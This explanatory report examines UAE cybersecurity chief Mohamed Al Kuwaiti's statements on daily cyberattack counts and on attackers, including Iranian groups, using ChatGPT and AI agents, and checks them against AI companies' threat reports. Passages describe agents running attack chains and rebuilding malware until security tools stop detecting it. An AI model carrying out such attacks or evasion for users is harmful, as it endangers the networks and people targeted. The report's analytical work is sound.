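# Mohamed Al Kuwaiti's public statements on AI-enabled cyberattacks against the UAE

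## Who Mohamed Al Kuwaiti is and where he makes his statements

Mohamed Al Kuwaiti heads cybersecurity for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and chairs its Cyber Security Council, the federal body that sets national cybersecurity policy. He regularly tells the public how many attacks the country's networks face, where they come from and what tools attackers use. He put the number at 50,000 a day in 2023 and as many as 800,000 in 2026, and he has said that attackers, including Iran, use artificial intelligence (AI) tools such as ChatGPT. News media in the Gulf and far outside it have repeated these statements.

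The Cabinet appointed him in 2020. According to his official biography, the World Economic Forum's *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti*, he has "legal authority over all aspects pertaining to securing the cyberspace" of the country. He started out as a military attaché at the UAE embassy in Washington and later held technical posts at the Ministry of Interior, including chief technology officer of its Counter Terrorism Center. From 2013 he worked at the National Electronic Security Authority, where he eventually ran relations with other government bodies at home and abroad.

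### The Council and the operations centre

The Council and Al Kuwaiti's job date from the same time. The Cabinet approved the Council on 29 November 2020, according to Arab News' *UAE cabinet approves new cybersecurity body, climate change envoy* (2020). The UAE Government lists the Council's tasks as developing a national strategy, a legal framework against cybercrime and a plan for responding to incidents. Under a text published by UAE Legislation, Al Kuwaiti also chairs a committee on cyber threats and malicious software, which includes the Supreme Council for National Security and other agencies.

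The national security operations centre (NSOC) is the one place in the country that might be able to produce a national count of attacks. A security operations centre is a team of analysts who watch a network's alarms and traffic records and act when something looks wrong. The Council operates the NSOC, which the UAE Government's *Cyber Incident Response Plan* describes as the central technical hub for national cyber incidents. Under the UAE Government's *National Cyber Security Governance Framework* (2026), each of the seven emirates has an appointed lead who connects the emirate's own monitoring to the national centre, while other leads regulate critical sectors and enforce standards there. In an interview that the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad printed as *50,000 electronic attacks countered daily by UAE Cybersecurity Council* (2025), Al Kuwaiti said that the centre has links to electricity,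 water, healthcare, energy and banking. Computer Weekly reported that the sectors' own operations centres also connect with one another and that their staff work round the clock.

Private firms do part of this work. In July 2025 the Council hired the American company Rilian Technologies and the Emirati cybersecurity company CPX to give the NSOC a platform that detects and responds to attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. According to Aletihad's *UAE Cyber Security Council to collaborate with Rilian Technologies, CPX Holding* (2025), the two firms were also to develop AI agents for this work. CPX, which is contracted to defend these networks, also helps shape the public account of the threats to them by publishing the *State of the UAE Cybersecurity Report 2025* with the Council. Feingold (2025), in *'AI is a new oil'*, cites that report on attackers'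 growing use of AI.

Al Kuwaiti is in a similar position. Few people can see more of the country's security alerts, which is a good reason to listen to him. But he is also responsible for the defence that his figures describe, and a large number of repelled attacks makes the threat look serious and the defence look effective. The figures may be accurate, but they need independent support before a reader can treat them as measurements.

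The Council's work follows a five-year National Cybersecurity Strategy with five pillars, which the Dubai Media Office lists as governance, protection, innovation, establishing and building, and partnership. Al Kuwaiti often lists them, though not always in the same form. For example, his lists differed at two events in Dubai on 14 October 2025. Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2025) reports a speech in which he named "policy and compliance" instead of building, while Feingold reports that he listed "technology building", as in the official text, at a World Economic Forum session. The difference matters little in a list of slogans, but it is a reason for caution when a factual claim rests on a single spoken phrase of his.

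### Where he speaks

The most prominent of his regular platforms is GITEX, Dubai's annual technology fair. The 2025 fair took place in October, but the organisers moved the 2026 fair to December and to a new site at Expo City, with a summit on 7 December and the exhibition from 8 to 11 December, according to GITEX's *The Boldest Reinvention of the World's Largest Tech & Startup Show*. Al Kuwaiti spoke on the summit day, in a session on who protects the digital life of states in the age of AI. His main announcement was that more than 15 per cent of the country's critical infrastructure organisations had begun to adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan carried the remarks in *Al Kuwaiti* (2026), an Arabic text from the state-run Emirates News Agency (WAM).

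GITEX is a trade show, and the Council does more there than speak. Al Bayan's *Cyber Security Council Presents National Readiness for Dealing with Cyber Incidents at GITEX* (2026) announced before the event that the Council had booked two stands and planned to sign agreements on cyber defence, research and training during the week. Many of the people who hear Al Kuwaiti describe the threat there sell protection against it. The same is true of the Gulf Information Security Expo and Conference (GISEC), a sister event for the security industry, where he made the 2020 appearance described below.

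He appears before officials at the World Governments Summit, also in Dubai. On 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the summit's first day, he told WAM that the national strategy would launch that week, and Aletihad published his remarks as *WGS 2025* (2025). In July 2026 he attended two United Nations events in Geneva, the AI for Good summit and the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, and received a prize for one of the UAE's programmes, according to Emarat Al Youm's *Head of the UAE Government's Cyber Security Council Wins World Summit Champion Award* (2026).

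WAM also interviews him outside conferences, and newspapers print the agency's text, as with the interview of 17 February 2025 about the operations centre. On 21 March 2026, three weeks into the war between the United States and Iran, WAM reported that he had visited operations centres in government, critical sectors and private companies during the holiday, and that he had given an assurance that the country was ready for any attack. Aletihad printed the text as *UAE maintains advanced cybersecurity ecosystem to address any potential cyber threats* (2026).

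His emphasis changes with his audience. News reports of 18 November 2026 cover two appearances. At the World Police Summit in Dubai, he described the methods Iran had used against the UAE. At a media forum in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, he talked about rumours, faked video and public trust, and called residents' awareness the first line of defence. Al Bayan's *Mohamed Al Kuwaiti* (2026) reported that he also divided digital threats at the forum into cybercrime, cyberterrorism, and cyber and hybrid warfare. He therefore counts false news as a threat, as well as intrusions into networks.

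### The terms

His statements are hard to interpret largely because he uses the word "attack" for events that differ greatly in seriousness. An attack attempt is any hostile contact with a network that its defences count, whether or not it could have done harm, such as a program trying a common password on a ministry's mail server and failing. A confirmed incident is an event that the Council has verified and recorded as affecting or targeting a particular organisation. Al Kuwaiti described a case this serious in September 2026, which *Hacker Calls the Head of "Cyber Security" and Asks for 5 Million Dollars* (Khalil, 2026) reported. An intruder broke into a private company that supports a government sector, reached its systems and data, then called Al Kuwaiti and asked for $5 million. People ordinarily call both kinds of event "attacks", and a country may have a great many attempts for each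 confirmed incident.

Threat actors are the people or groups who carry out cyberattacks. An advanced persistent threat (APT) group is a skilled, often state-backed threat actor that pursues chosen targets over a long time. It might steal an engineer's password at an oil company and then read the company's email for a year. A hacktivist attacks for a political cause, for example by taking a bank's website offline to protest a treaty.

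That last example would probably be a DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack, in which thousands of hijacked devices flood a site with requests until it stops working. Phishing tricks people into giving away information, as when a customer follows a link in a fake bank message and types their password into a copy of the bank's login page. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment, for example to make a hospital's patient records readable again. A wiper erases data permanently, so the victim can't recover it by paying. At the World Police Summit, Al Kuwaiti described wipers meant to erase systems and cause as much disruption as possible, according to Al Shouk (2026) in *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict*.

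### The appearance of December 2020

In an onstage interview on 6 December 2020, one week after the Cabinet approved the Council, Al Kuwaiti made most of the points he has made since. Dan Murphy of CNBC interviewed him at GISEC, which ran alongside GITEX that year. Gulf News, which has the fullest account, gives the session's title as "Ai Resiliency During the Cyber Pandemic Era". Al Kuwaiti repeated the phrase, saying that the country was going through a "cyber pandemic". Al-Monitor's *Cyberattacks in UAE up 250% during pandemic, Emirati cyber chief says* put those words at the top of its story.

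Murphy cited government data showing that security incidents had doubled in a year. Al Kuwaiti answered with a higher figure, "at least a 250 per cent increase" in attacks, which means at least three and a half times as many as the year before. He blamed the sudden move of school and work online during the coronavirus pandemic, for which neither the equipment nor people's habits were ready. The two figures may measure different things, since Murphy spoke of incidents and Al Kuwaiti of attacks "in many of those sectors". Gulf News reported no starting number, so the percentage can't be converted into a count.

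Al Kuwaiti named finance as one of the most attacked sectors and also mentioned health. He ranked phishing first among attack methods and ransomware second. He said Iran was the main country behind APT attacks in the region. Reports differ on how directly he accused the Iranian state. Gulf News presents Iran as a main actor, but The Times of Israel noted that he had not explicitly blamed the Iranian regime, and The National noted that he had not specified who was behind the attacks that originate there. An attack can start in a country without its government's involvement, from a criminal group or a hijacked computer. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2020) added that Iran has said it is itself a victim of hacking.

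The fourth element was the UAE's agreement in August 2020 to establish formal relations with Israel. Al Kuwaiti said this had opened the way to a wave of attacks on the UAE, some of them against the financial sector. Gulf News quoted him as attributing the attacks to "some other actors", which could include a state, while Dawn's version was "some other activists", which suggests hacktivists. Al-Monitor and The Times of Israel also have "activists", so he probably said that, but only a recording would confirm it. He did not say whether any of the attacks had succeeded, or give details of who carried them out.

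He generalized from the Israeli case, saying that a geopolitical event "is always followed by such attacks". He also said that some GISEC exhibitors were helping the UAE to detect and deter attackers, and that the country was making itself safe for everybody.

The February 2025 WAM interview has much the same structure, but Al Kuwaiti gave a daily count instead of a percentage and referred to "certain states or terrorist organisations" instead of Iran. He also offered stronger reassurance, saying the defences had stopped all of the more than 50,000 daily attacks on key sectors, Aletihad reported.

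A much larger test of his rule about geopolitics came in 2026, when war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February and soon reached the Gulf. Hancock (2026) recounted in *From missiles to malware* that drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in early March, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The outages disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

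## How many attacks a day he reports, and what is being counted

Al Kuwaiti's daily figure rose unevenly from 50,000 to 800,000, and several of the numbers in between contradict one another. He gave most of them in speeches and interviews, and the Council published the others under its own name.

The earliest daily figure dates from 2023, when he spoke to WAM at a conference in Abu Dhabi run by the software company Oracle. *UAE deters up to 50,000 cyberattacks per day* (Al Jundi, 2023) reports that he named banking, finance, health, and oil and gas as the main targets. Later that year he gave a running total instead, according to *UAE has thwarted 71 million cyber attacks this year, authorities say* (Al Shouk, 2023).

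At the start of 2025, the Council issued a statement about "cyberterrorist groups" in 14 countries. WAM distributed it, and Aletihad published it as *Cyber Security announces countering 200,000 cyberattacks daily from terrorist groups* (2025). Al Kuwaiti gave his own figures in the February interview about the operations centre, in May in Khaleej Times' *UAE works 'day and night' to fight off 200,000 daily cyberattacks* (2025), and in October at a meeting in Dubai, which Ata covered for Gulf News in *UAE faces nearly 150,000 cyberattacks everyday*.

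He spoke about numbers far more often in 2026. Ata (2026) reported on a session with Gulf finance officials on 3 February in *UAE cyber systems block 90,000 attacks on World Governments Summit*. A long WAM interview followed on 18 February, reported in Aletihad's *71.4% of cyber threats targeting UAE state-sponsored* (2026). After the war began, he addressed a telecoms summit, which Khaleej Times covered in *Iran ‘weaponises ChatGPT’ as cyberattacks on UAE triple to 600,000* (2026). He also made remarks to the newspaper Emarat Al Youm, which Ata relayed in *UAE faces up to 700,000 cyberattacks a day amid regional tensions*.

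The highest figure comes from a public awareness session in Fujairah. The Filipino Times reported it in *UAE faces 800,000 daily cyberattacks amid rising ai-driven threats*, which is undated, but What's Hot in UAE had the same story by 30 April 2026. The Council announced a similar figure in May. Rasheed's *UAE faces over 800,000 cyberattacks daily*, published on 10 October, repeats the May announcement and does not give a new count.

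The sources for the later months are Ata's *600,000 attacks a day*, an interview with the radio station Dubai Eye 103.8 (2026), and a session at the Arab Media Summit that Khalil reported. The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026) dates the one-day count from that session to Tuesday 15 September. The most recent number comes from the Council and appears in Al Bayan's *UAE Cyber Security Council Announces It Countered About 750,000 Attack Attempts* (2026). *UAE uncovers 40 terrorist groups as hackers target homes and critical infrastructure*, Ali's account of what Al Kuwaiti said about attacks in November, includes no daily figure.

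| Date | Speaker and occasion | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Al Kuwaiti, Oracle conference | Over 50,000 a day on "strategic national sectors" | Al Jundi |
| Autumn 2023 | Al Kuwaiti | More than 71 million in the first three quarters of the year | Al Shouk |
| 20 January 2025 | Council, statement | More than 200,000 a day on strategic sectors | Aletihad |
| 17 February 2025 | Al Kuwaiti, WAM interview | Average above 50,000 a day on key sectors | Aletihad |
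| 14 May 2025 | Al Kuwaiti | Average of 200,000 a day | Khaleej Times |
| October 2025 | Al Kuwaiti, to WAM in Dubai | Nearly 150,000 a day | Ata |
| 3 February 2026 | Al Kuwaiti, finance session | Can exceed 200,000 a day; 90,000 against the World Governments Summit | Ata |
| 18 February 2026 | Al Kuwaiti, WAM interview | "Over 90,000 to 200,000 breach attempts" a day | Aletihad |
| 1 April 2026 | Al Kuwaiti, telecoms summit | About 600,000 a day | Khaleej Times |
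| April 2026 | Al Kuwaiti, to Emarat Al Youm | 500,000 to 700,000 a day | Ata |
| By 30 April 2026 | Al Kuwaiti, Fujairah | Around 800,000 a day | The Filipino Times |
| May 2026 | Council, announcement | More than 800,000 a day "in recent months" | Rasheed |
| August 2026 | Al Kuwaiti, to Al Bayan | Around 600,000 a day | Ata |
| Early September 2026 | Al Kuwaiti, radio interview | Average of 600,000 to 800,000 a day since 28 February | Dubai Eye 103.8 |
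| September 2026 | Al Kuwaiti, Arab Media Summit | More than 640,000 in one day | Khalil |
| 20 October 2026 | Council, statement | About 750,000 "during the past period" | Al Bayan |

### Where the figures disagree

The figures first conflict in 2023. An article by Al Shouk reports both 50,000 attacks a day, the figure Al Kuwaiti was using that year, and 71 million attacks in the first three quarters. Over 273 days, 71 million attacks works out to about 260,000 a day, five times Al Kuwaiti's figure.

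The trend depends on which figure for 2023 is right. If the rate was 50,000 attacks a day, it rose 16-fold in three years. If it was 260,000, it fell or stayed flat until the war, since every figure for 2025 and early 2026 is below or close to that, and then roughly tripled.

In early 2025, the reported number of attacks a day fell by three-quarters in four weeks, from the Council's 200,000 to Al Kuwaiti's 50,000. By May it was back at 200,000, though no report from the time mentions a lull in attacks.

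The size of the wartime rise depends on the baseline. On 1 April Al Kuwaiti told Khaleej Times, "We used to have 200,000; now we are at about 600,000 attacks." That is a threefold increase, but six weeks earlier 200,000 had been the top of his range. The increase is nearly sevenfold from the bottom of that range, 90,000, and fourfold from the October 2025 figure.

His figures for the following months overlap but do not quite agree. In Fujairah he said the country faced 800,000 attacks a day even in relatively calm periods, though in the same month he had told Emarat Al Youm that the maximum was 700,000. Hancock, in Fortune (2026) in July, also gave a maximum of 700,000. In September Al Kuwaiti said the average since the war began was 600,000 to 800,000, the top of which equals his April figure for calm periods. The 640,000 attacks in one day that made headlines that month would fall within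 this average range.

The Council's October figure is the hardest to compare with the others. It is consistent with them if 750,000 was the count for one day, but if "the past period" was a month, it comes to 25,000 a day, half the 2023 figure. *UAE thwarts 750,000 cyberattack attempts targeting vital sectors* (Abdulhameed, 2026), the Syrian state news agency's version, omits even that vague phrase.

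### What might explain the differences

The 2023 figures may differ because they cover different networks. Al Kuwaiti gave the 50,000 for strategic national sectors and the 71 million for the UAE as a whole. If both are correct, four out of five attempts targeted networks outside those sectors, and the Council had some way of detecting them.

A difference in scope doesn't explain the early 2025 figures. The Council referred to "strategic sectors" in January and Al Kuwaiti to "key sectors" in February, which seem to mean much the same thing. He might have left out government networks, but the Council said 30 per cent of attacks targeted the government, so excluding those would still leave 140,000 a day.

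Some of his numbers are averages and others are closer to peaks. He told WAM in October 2025 that the daily total can more than double during global or regional tension, as Ata reported, and his February 2026 range is wide too. So the January 2025 figure could describe a bad spell and the February one a normal day. But the Council also gave a figure of about 200,000 in an announcement that seems to predate January, according to Al Jundi's *UAE Cyber Security Council announces successful countering of ransomware attacks*. The May and February figures were also both averages, so if both are right, the normal level of attacks quadrupled in three months.

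In February 2025, Al Kuwaiti may simply have repeated the number he had been using since 2023. The reports don't prove this, but it is the better explanation because the figure and most of the wording are the same.

Better detection would also raise the count. When the NSOC connects to another sector's monitoring, it begins to log attempts it could not see before, even if attackers do nothing new. None of the reports gives the number of networks behind a figure, so it is impossible to correct for this. The Council made a similar point in October 2026, saying that more detected attempts do not necessarily mean successful breaches and reflect the country's ability to find threats, according to Al Bayan.

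Still, at least part of the 2026 increase is probably real. The Russian security company Positive Technologies found that DDoS attacks made up 42 per cent of successful attacks in its Middle East data, and that they featured in 83 per cent of attacks in the first quarter of 2026, when the war broke out. Attacks in that quarter also largely determined which sectors were attacked most over the whole period. This is independent evidence of a wave of attacks in the region, but it doesn't show that the UAE's daily total tripled.

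### What counts as one attempt

The number of attempted attacks depends on how they are counted. Suppose someone runs a program that checks machines in the UAE one by one for outdated mail servers, and every firewall that blocks a request logs it. Aletihad, drawing on the *State of the UAE Cybersecurity Report 2025*, put the number of digital assets that make up the country's exposure at more than 223,800. One blocked request to each would produce about 223,800 log entries, more than Al Kuwaiti's figure for a whole day in 2025. Three to each would produce about 671,000, well within his wartime range. But an analyst who grouped the entries by sender would count a single scan, which may have found nothing.

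For other attack methods, too, the count depends on the unit. A program that guesses a thousand passwords for one account can be counted as one attack or a thousand login attempts, and a DDoS attack can be counted as one event or several million requests.

The Council's January 2025 statement used a broad definition of an attack. It attributed 27 per cent of all attacks to incorrect configurations and 15 per cent to scanning and login attempts, Aletihad reported. An incorrect configuration, such as a database that anyone on the internet can open, is a mistake by the defender that may lead to an attack but isn't itself an attack. Together the two categories account for 84,000 of the 200,000 daily attacks. The shares the statement gives for the most dangerous methods add up to 118 per cent, so either the categories overlap or somebody made an error.

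Al Kuwaiti's 2026 totals also include very serious attacks. He told Dubai Eye 103.8 that the attacks range from minor ones to wipers and supply chain attacks, in which the intruder gets in through a supplier.

Nicolai Solling, chief technology officer of the security company Help AG, told Al Shouk in 2023 that the company handled 50 potential incidents a day and generated two trillion data points a year. That is roughly 110 million data points for each potential incident. Depending on what it counted, Help AG could have reported 50 events a day or more than five billion.

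The Council has also counted attacks by victim. In 2025 a hacker calling himself "rose87168" claimed to have broken into Oracle Cloud's login systems and taken about six million customer records. Al Kuwaiti told WAM that the breach might have affected around 140,000 organisations worldwide, including 634 in the UAE. Economy Middle East reported that the Council then announced that national systems had responded to attacks aimed at 634 entities. Fast Company Middle East's *UAE’s cybersecurity systems repel 634 attacks on public and private sectors* gave the total as "634 attacks", although all of them stem from the one claimed intrusion into Oracle.

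Outside counts are much lower. Mastercard (2025) put the number of cyberattacks on the UAE in 2025 at over 17,000, a total the country would pass in under three hours at Al Kuwaiti's October rate of 150,000 a day. The gap does not show that either figure is wrong, and the ratio between them has no meaning. A yearly total of 17,000 can hardly include every blocked request, so Mastercard must be counting larger units, such as whole attacks or known cases. Private companies also see only some of the attacks on a country, usually those on their customers or those that attackers or victims make public.

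### The interview of 18 February 2026

Al Kuwaiti released his most detailed data ten days before the war. He told WAM that there had been 128 confirmed incidents since the start of the year and gave the percentage of each type. Multiplying each percentage by 128 gives almost exactly a whole number, and the results add up to 128, which suggests that the percentages come from an actual list of cases. The right-hand column below shows these calculated counts; WAM published only the percentages.

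| Type of incident | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Defacement (replacing a website's content) | 38.3% | 49 |
| Data leak | 25.8% | 33 |
| Data breach | 13.3% | 17 |
| Initial access (a first foothold in a network) | 10.2% | 13 |
| Ransomware | 7.8% | 10 |
| DDoS | 4.7% | 6 |

Applying the same method to his other percentages gives 63 incidents that attackers coordinated on the messaging app Telegram, 52 on open web forums and marketplaces, and 13 through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Hackers advertise and sell stolen data in such places, so many of the 128 incidents probably came to light through the attackers' own posts. A list compiled from such posts would miss the most secretive intrusions, because a spy reading a ministry's email has no reason to announce it.

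Al Kuwaiti ranked government administration first, with 9.4 per cent of incidents, and financial services second, with 9.3 per cent, according to Aletihad. Out of 128 incidents, both percentages must correspond to 12, so the two sectors were tied. Real estate had seven incidents, and luxury goods and jewellery had three. The dozen sectors he listed do not include electricity, water or healthcare.

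At 90,000 to 200,000 attempts a day, the 49 days from 1 January to 18 February would total 4.4 to 9.8 million attempts, or one confirmed incident for every 34,000 to 77,000 attempts. This ratio is calculated from Al Kuwaiti's figures, not published by him or WAM, and should not be treated as a failure rate. He described the attempts as aimed at the country's infrastructure, whereas some of the 128 incidents involved jewellers and marketing firms. The attempts also probably consist largely of automated scans that never had a chance of success, and logging more of them would improve the ratio even if no more intruders were stopped.

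Al Kuwaiti also said in the interview that all the daily attempts are "proactively thwarted", with no effect on services or data security. Yet he reported 33 data leaks, 17 data breaches and 13 cases in which someone gained a foothold. If he used those terms in their usual sense, some attempts succeeded.

The two statements can be reconciled, but each way of doing so narrows the claim. Some leaks may contain old or invented data, since he said in April that hostile networks publish fabricated material to damage reputations, but this would not explain genuine breaches. "All" may have covered only critical infrastructure, with private companies suffering the losses, although WAM's summary of the 128 mentions "government breaches". The most plausible reading is that he counts an attack as thwarted when the response team contains it quickly, since he said that all the incidents went through national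 procedures for rapid containment. "Thwarted" would then mean that the defenders limited the damage, not that they kept the attackers out.

His later statements are less absolute. In the April remarks that Ata relayed, he said the defences contain "most" threats. Khaleej Times reported him saying on 1 April that some sectors, particularly financial services, had recovered within 24 hours, which implies that some attacks had an effect.

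The interview's best-known number, 71.4 per cent, is the share of tracked threat actor groups that were state-sponsored. Al Kuwaiti said that the authorities were tracking 21 groups, of which 15 were state-sponsored, three criminal and three hacktivist. These counts do not show what share of attacks was state-sponsored, because one group may carry out a single intrusion in a year while another defaces 20 websites in a weekend.

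The figure is doubtful even as a share of attackers, because Al Kuwaiti mentioned another 60 hacktivist and criminal actors. If none of them are among the 21, there were 81 attackers, and the 15 state-sponsored groups made up less than a fifth. Defacement, the most common type of incident, is also more typical of hacktivists than of states. Al Kuwaiti did say that state-sponsored groups had carried out "a significant proportion" of the attacks, but he gave no number.

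## What he says about AI in attack and in defence

Al Kuwaiti makes three claims about attackers: AI improves their existing methods, AI agents carry out whole attacks, and Iran and its proxies use ChatGPT against the UAE. Outside evidence supports the first claim well and shows that agents can do much of the work in an attack. The claim about Iran is plausible, but the best-documented cases of Iranian hackers using ChatGPT involve other countries. Al Kuwaiti also says that AI will help defenders more than criminals. He has twice spoken of complete security, which his own accounts of attacks contradict.

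### What he says attackers do with AI

He most often describes AI as helping attackers with methods they already had. On a Sharjah Broadcasting Authority podcast, which Khaleej Times covered on 1 April 2026, he said hackers use it to look for weaknesses and to write malicious code and fluent phishing messages that exploit current events. A month later he said AI had made attacks faster, more convincing, cheaper and easier to scale, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE warns of AI-driven cyber-attacks during regional crisis* (2026). On 29 October he told an audit conference in Dubai that criminals also use it for fraud, money laundering and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people), Al Bayan reported.

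Al Kuwaiti has made a stronger claim about AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. At the finance session of 3 February 2026, he said that they enable entire chains of attack, from creating and activating malware to extortion and fraudulent messages. Ata paraphrased him, so it is unclear whether he meant that one agent ran everything or that people directed several tools. In November he said that attackers had tried to get into institutions with AI agents, some of them using invented identities. Ali quoted him as saying that AI had become "the attacker, the adviser, the operator and the designer".

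His best-known claim about Iran comes from the Sharjah podcast. "Hackers are using AI, including ChatGPT and WormGPT, to program viruses," he said, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Deploys ChatGPT in Growing Cyber Offensive Against UAE, Says Official*. Criminals have used the name WormGPT to sell chatbots without the usual safety limits. That sentence doesn't mention Iran, but he went on to describe a network of more than 40 proxy organisations and sympathisers, and "the Iranian side" using hidden online markets. He was more direct in remarks that CXO Insight Middle East published on 1 May, saying that hostile actors including Iran had recently used ChatGPT and other tools in operations against the UAE.

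On 8 September, at the Hili Forum, he added that AI makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Al Bayan reported him as saying that it is sometimes difficult to know whether the source is a state, an organisation or an individual. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a similar conclusion that month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign of a well-funded state, but Anthropic found individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

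Elsewhere he is more confident about attribution. In February he classed the groups he was tracking as state-sponsored, criminal or hacktivist, and in November he said that the national defence system had let specialists identify who was behind the attacks. He doesn't contradict himself, since he called only some attacks hard to attribute. Anthropic linked one of its cases to Russian espionage, based partly on the hackers' methods and choice of targets. But if AI helps attackers disguise themselves, an accusation against Iran needs evidence that other people can check.

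### What outside evidence shows

Al Kuwaiti has not published a case file, a sample of AI-written malware or an estimate of the share of attacks that involve AI. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how much his claims matter, because most of them would be true whether attackers used AI in one attack in a thousand or in nearly all of them.

He also hasn't explained how the Council knows which tools attackers use. A bank that receives a phishing email can see the email, but not the chatbot conversation that may have produced it. To name ChatGPT with confidence, an investigator would need information from its maker, OpenAI, or from the attacker's files. Traces in malicious code can suggest that an AI model wrote it, but may not identify the model. The Council could have identified the tools through a partner company or through intelligence it can't publish.

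AI companies can see how people use their models, so their reports are a useful check. In October 2024 OpenAI described two Iranian groups that had used ChatGPT. CyberAv3ngers, which researchers believe is a front for the Iranian government, used it to research industrial control equipment. Storm-0817 sought help with malware for stealing information from Android phones and had ChatGPT translate LinkedIn profiles into Persian, according to SecurityWeek. In *STORM-2035* (2025), OpenAI reported banning accounts that a likely Iranian operation had used to write social media comments about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics.

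None of those cases involved an attack on the UAE. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) three days before the war, too early to cover the period Al Kuwaiti was describing. The case titles in the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mention romance scams and a Chinese influence operation, among other things, but not Iran or the UAE.

Google's threat intelligence team found that APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, used AI models in late 2025 to search for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. By September 2026 the group was also using models, including Google's Gemini, to help build its attack infrastructure, Ynetnews reported in *Google: Iran expanding AI use in cyberattacks and influence operations*.

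*AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, published by the security company Recorded Future in July 2026, is the fullest independent account of Iran's wartime use of AI. One of its cases comes close to what Al Kuwaiti described. Ababil of Minab, a hacktivist persona with probable ties to Iran's intelligence ministry, reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script that deleted databases in an attack on 11 April. But the victim was Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service, and the attack came after the Sharjah podcast, so it can't have been the basis for his claim. In another case, the Iranian group MuddyWater attacked targets in the Middle East and North Africa with malware that contained emojis. The security company Group-IB took the emojis as a sign of AI because human programmers rarely leave them in such code.

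Recorded Future concluded that AI had very likely accelerated what Iranian hackers were already doing, without giving them new capabilities. In one campaign against Iranian activists, which analysts tentatively linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, AI helped the hackers work quickly but could not make up for their poor technical understanding. This supports Al Kuwaiti's modest claim that AI makes familiar attacks faster and more convincing, but it doesn't confirm his account of the UAE. Recorded Future reports that attacks on the country doubled in March, but it cites an article in Wired Middle East, and the figure may ultimately come from Emirati officials.

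The pattern is similar outside Iran. OpenAI found in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the people it banned were adding AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 reported productivity gains for attackers. The May edition found that attackers most often use language models as ordinary people do, for research and troubleshooting. It also reported the first case in which Google believed that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

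There is also good evidence that attackers use AI agents. In November 2025, three months before Al Kuwaiti's remarks to the finance officials, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely by itself. By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers of every class it investigated working this way. In the Russian case, agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. In another case, criminals stole login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they show what agents can do but not how often attackers use them.

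AI companies see only part of what attackers do, because attackers spread their work across several companies' models and some run open models that no company monitors. The absence of an Emirati victim from these cases is therefore only weak evidence against what Al Kuwaiti says. Iranian hackers used ChatGPT before and during the war, and it would be surprising if none of them had used it against the UAE. But that is an inference from their behaviour elsewhere, and nothing Al Kuwaiti has published confirms it.

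### Whether AI in cyber warfare was "previously non-existent"

On the Sharjah podcast, Al Kuwaiti said that the use of AI in cyber warfare was "previously non-existent, but today it is widespread". The first half is wrong if "previously" means before the war. OpenAI had described the two Iranian groups almost a year and a half earlier, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were already using malware that relied on AI while running.

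Earlier statements by the Council also contradict him. Around the start of 2025, it announced that it had detected complex hacking attempts supported by AI, according to Rasheed's *UAE Cyber Security Council calls for stronger vigilance*. The Council's 2025 report with CPX described state-sponsored attackers building AI into their methods, and Al Kuwaiti himself warned of "the rise in AI-driven attacks", Gulf News reported. His remarks about agents also came before the war.

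He may have meant a longer period, or distinguished warfare from crime. Either would make the sentence easier to defend, though CyberAv3ngers is hard to exclude from cyber warfare. He was more moderate in his speech to the telecoms summit on 1 April, saying that attack methods had changed slightly since before the conflict, with more use of AI, disinformation and multi-stage attacks. A slight change fits the outside evidence better than a change from nothing to widespread use.

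### The Council's statement of 21 February 2026

One week before the war, the Council announced that it had stopped organised cyberattacks "of a terrorist nature" on the country's digital infrastructure and vital sectors. The attackers had tried to enter networks, deploy ransomware and run phishing campaigns against national platforms. They had also used AI to develop sophisticated tools, which the Council called a "qualitative shift" in terrorist groups' methods, according to Aletihad's *UAE Cybersecurity Council announces systematic terrorist cyberattacks targeting vital sectors thwarted* (2026). The statement did not quote Al Kuwaiti.

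The Council did not name any group, victim or AI tool, and did not mention Iran. It also did not say when the attacks happened or how many there were. Without these details, it is impossible to match the announcement to any outside report, or to tell whether it describes one campaign or several months of activity.

The word "terrorist" also needs explaining, since criminals routinely use ransomware and phishing. The Council said that the attackers wanted to destabilise the country and disrupt essential services, so it seems to have classified them by their aim, but it offered no evidence of that aim. Three days earlier, Al Kuwaiti had said that most of the groups he tracked were state-sponsored. The label has varied since then. In April he spoke of more than 40 proxy groups and sympathisers. In November Ali reported more than 40 "terrorist organisations", while Al Bayan's account of Al Kuwaiti's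 appearance in Ajman mentions more than 40 entities or organisations. These may well be the same groups, in which case the label depends on who is speaking or writing.

### How AI is supposed to help defenders

Al Kuwaiti was optimistic about AI in defence before he warned about Iran and ChatGPT. On a GITEX podcast in 2024 he called AI a "game-changer" and praised its use in detecting threats early, according to Dubai Eye's *AI a 'game-changer' in tackling cyberattacks*. Dubai Eye's report is careless, since it gives 71 million attacks for the first quarter of 2024, the same figure he had earlier reported for the first three quarters of 2023.

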